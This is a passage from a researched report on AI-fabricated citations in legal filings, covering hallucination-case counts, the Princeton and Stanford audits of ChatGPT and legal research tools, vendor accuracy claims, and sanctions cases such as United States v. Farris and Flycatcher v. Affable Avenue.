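4. what share of the faulty filings a court notices and writes about.

Multiplying the four numbers gives roughly the number of cases that Charlotin could find. Judging whether AI-assisted drafting is getting safer requires the third number, which can't be determined from the database.

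*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a blog post from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the 955 or so hallucination cases that Charlotin had documented, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI or nobody cited a precedent, and Clio warns that the count covers only errors that someone caught. The result is therefore a poor measure of how risky it is to draft a brief with a chatbot.

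Estimates of how many filings involve AI vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that, among the complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. To calibrate their method, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as examples of text they could be confident AI had helped write. They also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

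Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants in federal courts and estimated that AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the detector's published test did not include legal text, and that such detectors often flag human writing, especially by non-native English speakers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) instead measures sentence length, vocabulary and word variety in federal complaints by self-represented litigants. It finds a net increase of 9.8% in complaints that resemble AI writing, or 13.9% among those not written on a standard form, and treats this as a proxy for AI use.

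All these studies suggest that AI drafting has grown a lot, but their estimates of how much differ. They also provide little information about briefs, where most case citations appear. There are also surveys of lawyers. In one by the State Bar of Texas, the share who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026). That share presumably includes lawyers who only use AI to summarise emails, so it doesn't measure how many briefs are drafted with AI either.

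The share of errors that courts catch is even less certain. eDiscovery Today argues that better detection can't explain the rise in 2025, because it would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This counts against the idea that Charlotin became better at searching, but judges and opponents may still have become better at noticing fakes. If a court overlooked an invented case in 2023, it wrote no decision about it for Charlotin to find later.

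The court in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* encouraged lawyers to flag citation errors, because otherwise "the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected" (quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*). If lawyers follow this advice, more cases will be recorded even if the number of fake citations does not rise.

### The same count with a falling error rate

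The count can be misleading, as this example shows. Suppose lawyers in one state submit 100,000 filings with case citations each year, and the share they draft with AI matches the Texas survey's figures of 30% in 2024 and 62% in 2026. The other percentages in the table are invented.

| | 2024 | 2026, version A | 2026, version B | 2026, version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 30,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 |
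| Share with a fabricated citation | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 300 | 310 | 620 | 310 |
| Share that a court catches and writes about | 10% | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 30 | 31 | 31 | 124 |

In version A, the error rate of AI-assisted filings halves, but lawyers draft twice as many of them, so the number of recorded cases barely changes, at 31. In version B, the error rate stays the same and twice as many fakes reach the courts, but courts catch a smaller share of them, so the count is again 31. In version C, the error rate halves as in version A, but courts look much harder for fakes and the count quadruples.

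The real decline in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Better tools may explain it, as Charlotin believes, but judges may also have grown used to fake citations and stopped writing about each one. People who look at the database therefore reach opposite conclusions. Langham calls the problem systemic, and Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it was "metastasizing in size". Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". The figures support Langham and Pfefferkorn on growth up to early 2026, but they can't show whether fake citations are common or rare among AI-assisted filings.

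### An audit that nobody has published

Oliver Roberts has proposed requiring courts to report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office, according to *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) in the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina. This would produce a more complete list than one researcher can compile from searches and tips, but it would still miss every fake citation that no court noticed.

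To estimate how many fabricated citations go unnoticed, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of recent filings. Nobody appears to have published such an audit. Liu and colleagues collected 245 federal appeal briefs, but they chose briefs from before 2022 to avoid AI-generated text, and chose appeals because they expected the citations to be good.

The sample would need to be large. If one filing in 1,000 contained a fabricated citation, a random sample of 1,000 filings would have about a 37% chance of including none. With 3,000 filings that chance falls to about 5%, but the auditors would have to check every citation in 3,000 documents.

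## How often do AI tools get legal citations wrong?

Researchers can measure the error rate of AI tools by giving them legal tasks and checking the results, whereas court records can't provide a rate for AI drafting. In the most relevant test of chatbots, about 1% to 25% of citations were fabricated, depending on the model. The best-known audit of specialised legal research tools found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. The audit counted whole answers instead of single citations and included many other kinds of error, so these figures don't show that chatbots are safer than legal tools.

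### Early tests of chatbots

In a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, general-purpose language models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions on average, according to Magesh and colleagues. One task gave a model a case's reporter citation and year and asked for its main holding. To label the answers, Dahl's team compared two answers to the same question, since contradictory answers can't both be right. This method misses any mistake a model makes twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as correct.

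Those models are now old. Lawyers also have little reason to ask a chatbot that question, since someone who has a case's citation can open the case and read the holding. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Park* instead wanted a case to support a legal point.

### Eight ChatGPT models and 8,000 citations

To get closer to what goes wrong in court, the Princeton researchers wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like the ones in which courts had found hallucinations. They gave each prompt to eight ChatGPT models, from a GPT-3.5 model of late 2023 to GPT-5.1 of late 2025. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, which self-represented litigants and many lawyers are likely to use. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document, and the researchers checked them all on CourtListener and Westlaw.

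Liu and colleagues counted only fabricated citations, including those that put the wrong case name on a real reporter reference. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The count excluded invented quotations and misstated authorities, so the share of citations with any serious error was probably higher.

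The GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies by chance, gave a p-value of 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, and the cases they cite are less familiar. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. A less famous case may fit the client's facts better, but a lawyer is less likely to know it and has to look it up.

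This shift towards obscure cases does not by itself explain the rise in fabrications. Although a model's training data contains less about obscure cases, the GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases and had the lowest fabrication rate. Something else must have changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the experiment does not identify it.

The results are evidence against the prediction that fabricated citations would disappear as models improved. However, the newest model in the experiment dates from late 2025, so the results do not refute Charlotin's view that better tools explain the fall in recorded cases during 2026.

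### What these rates mean for a whole brief

One fabricated citation is enough to get a lawyer sanctioned, and a brief can contain dozens of citations. If each citation has a probability *p* of being fabricated and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even at a rate of 1.23%, the chance for a brief with 40 citations is 1 − 0.9877^40, or about 39%.

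| Fabrication rate | Chance of at least one in 10 citations | Chance of at least one in 40 citations | Average number in 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 94% | more than 99.9% | 10 |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 93% | 2.6 |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 12% | 39% | 0.5 |

To bring the chance for a 40-citation brief below 5%, a model would have to fabricate fewer than about one citation in 780.

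The errors are probably not independent. A model that has no real case to cite on a narrow point may invent several, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz, while a brief on a well-known point may contain none. If fabrications always came in groups of five, then at a rate of 1.23%, only about 10% of 40-citation briefs would contain any, instead of 39%, but each of those would have five. The percentages in the table are therefore more likely too high than too low, at least for these prompts.

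The chance of at least one fabrication also rises with the number of citations. At the same 1.23% rate per citation, it is 22% for 20 citations and 39% for 40. Liu and colleagues add that cheaper drafting will probably lead people to file more documents, so the total amount of checking could grow even if error rates fell.

### How the Stanford audit worked

Lawyers who pay for a legal AI tool have a reason to expect better results, since it can search a database of real cases before it answers. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested this in 2024 and published the final version of their audit in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. They examined three products:

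- Lexis+ AI, the research chatbot from LexisNexis;
- AI-Assisted Research, the equivalent on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw;
- Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which searches only a collection of guides and articles by the company's own lawyers.

For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which had to answer without a database.

The researchers preregistered the audit's 202 questions on 22 March 2024, depositing the list before the test so that they could not later pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice materials for the bar exam. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagree or a newer decision has replaced an older one. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case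 holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded each answer by hand for correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if what it says about the law is true and relevant to the question. It is grounded if it cites legal sources that support its main claims. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The claim is correct, and it is grounded if the answer cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is "misgrounded" if the answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if the answer has no citation.

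The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, since they make no false claim. Only answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

This definition is broad, and people can disagree about how to apply it. A fourth person, using only the written instructions, graded 48 of the answers again and agreed with the original grade on 41.

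### What the audit found

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. This supports the vendors' claim that retrieval helps, though the comparison may slightly favor the legal tools. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable to those of the legal tools. GPT-4 had no database to search, so discouraging it from hedging left it few ways to avoid mistakes.

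Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly by leaving most questions without a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about 45% for each of the two Thomson Reuters tools. Magesh and colleagues found that when the Thomson Reuters tools answered directly, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

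Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, but length is probably only part of the explanation. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer and made errors at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to roughly 26%, still below Westlaw's 33%.

The tools did best on the false-premise questions and often corrected the mistake. This is encouraging because earlier research had found that chatbots tend to agree with mistaken users. But these questions were easier to pass because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct.

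The audit doesn't show how often these products make mistakes in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say their figures are not estimates for all legal queries. A hard test is a fair way to check vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. The audit also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether lawyers using ordinary search would have made fewer mistakes.

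### A real case cited for a rule it overturned

One of Lexis+ AI's errors concerned whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver can't show identification. Lexis+ AI answered that a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet is reasonable. It relied on *Arturo D.*, which had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353, in support. But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so it contradicts the answer.

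Most quick checks would miss this. The citation leads to a real decision with the right name, and since that decision overturns *Arturo D.*, it must discuss the same kind of search. Running *Lopez* through a citator would not expose the problem either, because *Arturo D.* is the case that was overturned. The lawyer would have to look up *Arturo D.* separately or read *Lopez* closely enough to see what the court decided.

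A citator can give false reassurance. When Lexis+ AI applied the overruled abortion standard from *Casey*, it linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which only described that standard. *Reynolds* was still valid, so the list of sources showed it with a positive symbol from Shepard's. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

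### Why retrieval does not prevent these errors

A RAG system has to find the right documents and then describe them correctly, and it can fail at either step.

Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question. They convert the question and the documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts are similar. In law, a similar text can easily be the wrong one because it may come from another state, concern a different statute or describe a rule that a higher court has since rejected. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

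The search can also return an irrelevant case when no relevant one exists. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the system picked it because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

The language model may misread even the right document. Court opinions describe the parties' arguments and lower courts' decisions, and these passages can look like the court's own ruling. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by Linden, the company that ran the game. In another answer, the tool wrote that a California court had found a ban on running a grocery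 store potentially unenforceable, but that was the trial court's view, which the appeal court had reversed.

The two main products seemed to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. The researchers inferred these causes by comparing each answer with the list of retrieved documents, since they couldn't see exactly which passages the model had received.

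Some safeguards may create new problems. The researchers several times saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system writes its text first, then adds citations, leaving out any case that KeyCite has red-flagged. If so, the lawyer gets the outdated rule without the citation that would have led to the warning.

### Which Thomson Reuters product should the audit have tested?

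The first version of the audit, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics called this a comparison of apples and oranges, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, "which is not its intended use".

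The critics were right that the researchers had quoted a claim about a product they hadn't tested. Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, had said of the Westlaw product that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, tried one of the audit's examples on that product, a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had answered as if she had, but the Westlaw product corrected the mistake.

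The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. Daniel Ho, a co-author, told LawSites that this illustrated how little transparency there was in the market. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they ran the same questions on the tool in late May.

The new results did not help the company much. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Its hallucination rate was also nearly double that of its main competitor, a comparison that LawSites put in the headline of *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Lambert's example was real, but it was a poor guide to the results on the other 202 questions.

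In a post that Practice Source carried, Dahn responded that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, because customers may ask easier questions than the researchers did. The figure is also hard to evaluate because it depends on which questions the company used and what it counted as accurate.

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, also objected. He told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company, that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that a new version of Lexis+ AI had come out in late April. The researchers agree that their results don't cover that version.

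### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

The audit mattered commercially because vendors had made strong promises. Charlotin's 2026 LLRX article, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, compared old and current versions of the vendors' web pages.

| Product | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | "hallucination-free linked legal citations" | The same page now has "trustworthy" in place of "hallucination-free" |
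| CoCounsel (Casetext, later Thomson Reuters) | "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters aims to reduce or minimise hallucinations and tells users to verify everything |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | "only real cases and materials" | "Trust but verify" |

LexisNexis's claim depended on the word "linked". According to Pfeifer, a link means that the user can open the cited document, and a missing link is a warning that the system couldn't validate the citation. This feature is useful and addresses the problem in *Mata*, where there was no document to open. But a link doesn't show that the document supports the answer. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be "hallucination-free" in this sense.

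Some lawyers believed the promises. One told a court that he had relied on Lexis+ AI's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy", and the court fined him $3,500. Another said that the makers of Eve, a drafting program, had assured his firm in training sessions that the program had safeguards to minimise hallucinations. These lawyers had an obvious motive to blame the vendors, but the advertising they describe did exist.

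Charlotin had expected vendors' claims to be worse. Thomson Reuters told lawyers to check the sources in the same article where it promised to "avoid" hallucinations, and he found little evidence that Harvey, another large legal AI company, had ever promised hallucination-free outputs. He adds that sales staff and trainers have probably been more optimistic than the written material.

### Is the audit out of date?

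Charlotin calls the Stanford audit "very nice" but "old and outdated", and writes that people who still cite it against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe". He thinks legal tools and general models both hallucinate much less now. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) also urges caution, because the audit predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the August 2025 version of CoCounsel.

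He is right about the percentages, because nobody should use a figure from spring 2024 as the error rate of a product on sale today. Two later pieces of evidence bear on the separate question of whether the same kinds of error persist.

In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared AI products with lawyers on legal research. Law firms including Paul Hastings and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions they considered typical of private practice, along with model answers. The study tested ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%.

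The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the three legal products. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT may have done about as well as the legal products partly because its web search was on by default, whereas GPT-4 in the Stanford audit couldn't look things up.

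These results support Charlotin's view that current tools are useful and that general chatbots have become more competitive. They are less informative about LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI had invited the most widely used vendors and lets participants withdraw before publication. It says some vendors signed up for the legal research test but later chose not to be included, though it does not name them. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published.

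If vendors with poor scores are more likely to use their right to withdraw, the published results look better than the market as a whole. CoCounsel appeared in an earlier Vals report, from February 2025, but only on tasks such as summarising documents, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

The Vals scores also can't be converted into a rate of fabricated citations. Graders gave partial credit, so a product could lose points for a weak source as well as for a false one. The lawyers may also have lost points because their short answers sometimes left out parts of the model answer. Most importantly, the test did not ask anyone to find sources for a particular argument, which was the task in both *Mata* and *Park*.

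### United States v. Farris

The other later evidence is a court decision about CoCounsel, whose original makers had said that it did not make up facts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, dealt with two briefs that Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, had filed for John Farris. Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial judge had increased his sentencing level because of his leadership role in drug trafficking. The court had appointed Howe, at public expense, to challenge that increase.

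Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. He had a staff member upload documents from the trial court so that the program could write a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours. The main brief reached the court on 21 October, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*. Its file name was still "CoCounsel Skill Results", which first made the judges suspicious.

All the authorities the court questioned were real, but three quotations in the brief did not appear in them. One, attributed to *United States v. Washington*, read "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The judges looked for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so Howe had not merely attached a real quotation to the wrong case.

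The brief also misstated what two of the cases had decided. It cited *Washington* as reversing an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, but that defendant had conceded his role as a director and supervisor. The court had ruled for him on a separate point about how to count participants.

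Howe admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him with another lawyer and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. Farris had to wait while the new lawyer wrote new briefs. The judges held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. They cited the Stanford audit to support the point that lawyers must understand a tool's weaknesses even when the tool comes from a trusted provider.

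One case can't establish how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. The main evidence of how the errors arose is Howe's account, and he had edited the draft himself. Still, he had little to gain from inventing this explanation, because he accepted full responsibility for the errors. The product in this case was newer than those in the audit, but it made the same kind of mistake as Westlaw's older tool, reporting the opposite of what a court decided. So although the audit's percentages are out of date, its warning that AI tools can describe real cases falsely still applies.

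*Farris* also shows a gap in the research. The Stanford audit and the Vals report tested answers to questions, while Howe used CoCounsel to draft a whole brief. The Princeton experiment did test drafting, but only with ChatGPT, and under its definition all the errors in Howe's brief (the three quotations and the two misstated holdings) would have counted as correct citations.

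## Why do lawyers file citations they have not checked?

Steven Howe admitted to the Sixth Circuit that he had not properly checked his CoCounsel draft, and many other lawyers have made similar admissions. Their reasons are harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from answers to orders to show cause, which lawyers write, often under oath, while a judge is deciding whether to punish them.

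404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, from September 2025, draws on court records from dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The reporters started with Charlotin's database, which then had just over 410 cases. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but very few responded. Lawyers most often blamed their assistants, but also illness, a death in the family, internet failures and pressure to take on more work. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reviewed 23 sanctions cases and found that the most common excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI. Other lawyers admitted using the software themselves and explained why they had trusted it.

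### Taking a chatbot for a search engine

In the South Carolina bankruptcy case *In re Richburg*, a lawyer with 40 years of experience was rushing to draft a motion over a weekend. According to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*, he asked Microsoft Copilot to find supporting case law and included the nonexistent cases it returned without checking them. He later expressed remorse for his "blind reliance" on the tool, and the court ordered him to take courses on AI but did not fine him. Schwartz had made the same mistake in *Mata*. Ars Technica reported that a California lawyer claimed he mistook Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, for ordinary search results.

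This mistake is understandable because each result on Westlaw or Google Scholar links to a document, so a lawyer who finds a case there has no reason to check separately that it exists. A chatbot can supply a citation without the document. This difference only partly explains the mistake, because lawyers also have to read the cases they find with a search engine, and anyone who had tried to open the fabricated cases would have discovered the problem.

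Lawyers' claims that they did not know the risks of AI have become less believable over time. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi wrote that ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse, if it ever was one, according to Legal Newsline's *AI hallucinations in Dallas lawyer's brief lead to sanctions*.

### Lack of time

In May 2026, Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, told a federal judge in California that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints". The motion contained invented quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). An Indiana lawyer in 404 Media's collection blamed the court for giving him only three days. He had asked a paralegal to write the brief and said he had no time to review it carefully. Liu and colleagues describe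 three more cases in which lawyers cited lack of time as a reason.

A short deadline makes an unchecked filing more likely because it gives the lawyer a reason to draft with AI and leaves less time to check the draft. However, all litigators have deadlines, and court records include only lawyers whose errors someone caught. To show that time pressure causes these failures, researchers would have to compare these lawyers with equally busy ones who did check.

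### Trust in a vendor

A Washington lawyer told a court that after 20 years of using Westlaw, they had switched to Lexis and its AI product, Protégé. They had "never had a problem" with it, so they ignored Lexis's warning to check the citations. They then edited the brief with two writing programs, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, and said they hadn't noticed that it now contained added quotations and a case that did not exist.

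Past success is weak evidence that a tool is safe. If a tool puts a false citation in one in ten briefs, a lawyer has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting five clean briefs in a row. A lawyer who did not check the earlier briefs can't know whether they were clean.

Courts often can't confirm that the vendor's product was at fault. A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted version of Westlaw. She could not give the court the research history, because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended from practice.

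### Using AI to check AI

Herbert Brooks sued the retailer Lowe's after he allegedly tripped over a security cable in one of its Louisiana stores. Before the trial, his lawyers filed a brief asking Judge Jerry Edwards to exclude some evidence. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Edwards (2026) writes that two of the brief's citations made him suspicious. The brief cited both cases for a rule about earlier settlements and verdicts, but neither mentioned the subject, and the cited page of one was about sanctions.

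Edwards then checked the other citations. In all, he found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions. Two were close to the real text, with "policy" in place of "purpose" and "tortfeasor" in place of "defendant".

Paul Wilkins, one of Brooks's lawyers, said that Claude had written the brief. A law clerk who reviewed the draft for him had found invented quotations. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff", the judge wrote in his order of 18 May 2026, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and, according to The Straits Times, sent him on a three-hour course.

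Wilkins knew that Claude invented quotations, because the clerk had shown him. He seems to have assumed that pointing out the errors would fix them. But to correct an invented quotation, someone has to open the decision and copy the right words. Unless Claude had the text of the decisions, it could only write another plausible sentence.

Using AI on a draft after checking its citations can also make that check unreliable. In September 2025, four lawyers told a federal judge in New York that they had confirmed two citations but had not properly rechecked them after using AI, according to Mealey's *Lawyers Blame Lack Of Review For AI Citation Errors* (2025).

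### Claiming a check that did not happen

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, filed two briefs that cited many nonexistent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered her to describe in detail how she had drafted them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces much of his ruling.

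Lindsay answered that she "manually" compares case names, docket numbers and reporter citations with the originals in legal databases. She called this her typical process but never swore that she had followed it for these briefs. Gorenstein found any suggestion that she had "obviously false", because a manual check would have exposed each fake citation instantly.

He counted a citation as fake only if nobody could find the case by name or if the citation led somewhere unrelated to Lindsay's argument. He left out real cases with a wrong volume or page number, real citations with a wrong case name, and real cases whose holdings Lindsay had completely mischaracterised. An honest checker might overlook a wrong page number, but could hardly confirm a case that doesn't exist.

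Lindsay later wrote that Lexis's AI features "may very well" have generated the citations. She did not say which features she had used or how they had produced the fakes, and Gorenstein rejected her explanation. He concluded that she had used an AI program without checking its output, and he fined her $2,500. Two months after his first order, she had filed an appeal brief containing two more fabricated citations.

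### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Steven Feldman gave several of these explanations in one case. He worked alone and represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies that the toy maker Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement and related claims. On 20 June 2025, he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, and it attributed false quotations to several real ones.

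Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, Top Experience, noticed the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of them and gave him until the next afternoon to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had collected some of the cases when he had access to Casetext, a research service that Thomson Reuters later absorbed into Westlaw. He wrote that he could not afford to keep subscribing and so was "unable to verify certain citations". He also asked MacMull to check the corrected version, but MacMull refused. On 24 June, Feldman claimed to have told the court about the problem. He had not, so MacMull told the court two days later, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla issued an order to show cause.

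Feldman's answer quoted Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* and compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria. It also contained another false quotation, a sentence he attributed to the *Mata* ruling to argue that he had behaved better than the lawyers in that case. Failla searched for the words on Google and found them in a law firm's article about *Mata*.

Feldman called his errors "inadvertent". In her order of 18 July, Failla (2025) replied that he had a duty to confirm that the cases were real and had chosen not to. He had promised to adopt "database reconciliation procedures" that involved consulting "archival legal resources", and she wrote that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research".

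Three weeks later, he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", with two reporter references that led to unrelated cases. He had meant a different *Himmelstein*, a decision of New York's highest court that he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. He sent the judge a Google Scholar screenshot as proof that his citation existed, but it showed a case about credit reports with a similar name and a different citation. He also complained that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s]" of Westlaw and Lexis. That was true, but he did not need either service to find the correct case, which was the first result in his own free search.

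At a hearing on 22 August, Feldman testified that he had found cases for the first brief through Google and vLex, a cheaper research service. He said he then ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". When Failla asked whether he had fully checked the citations himself, he answered, "Correct, I did not." He knew he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association's library, but said he "didn't have the time" to go.

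If three rounds of AI review took place, they were very ineffective. Had each round caught half of the remaining fakes, the brief would have needed about 112 fake cases at the start for 14 to remain, but it cited only 60 cases in total. Feldman suggested that the review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe this and accepted only that the fakes were AI hallucinations.

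In her sanctions opinion of 5 February 2026, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, and she entered judgment against his client. She wrote that even if his whole account were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work, according to the National Law Review (2026).

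### How far can these explanations be trusted?

Failla wrote that Feldman gave many answers, "only a few of which were true". In an Alabama case, *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the judge also found that the lawyer, Joshua Watkins, had feigned contrition and changed his stories when it suited him, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). Watkins claimed he had kept his clients fully informed about his misconduct, but the judge believed a client who disputed this.

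Judges can sometimes disprove a lawyer's explanation themselves. In December 2025, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ordered a Dallas lawyer, Heather Hersh, to explain false citations and quotations in a brief, according to the court's opinion (Elrod, 2026). Hersh said she had taken the citations from free databases such as CourtListener and Justia. The court searched those databases and did not find the citations. She then admitted using AI but said she had used it only to improve her prose. The judges did not believe that either, and fined her $2,500.

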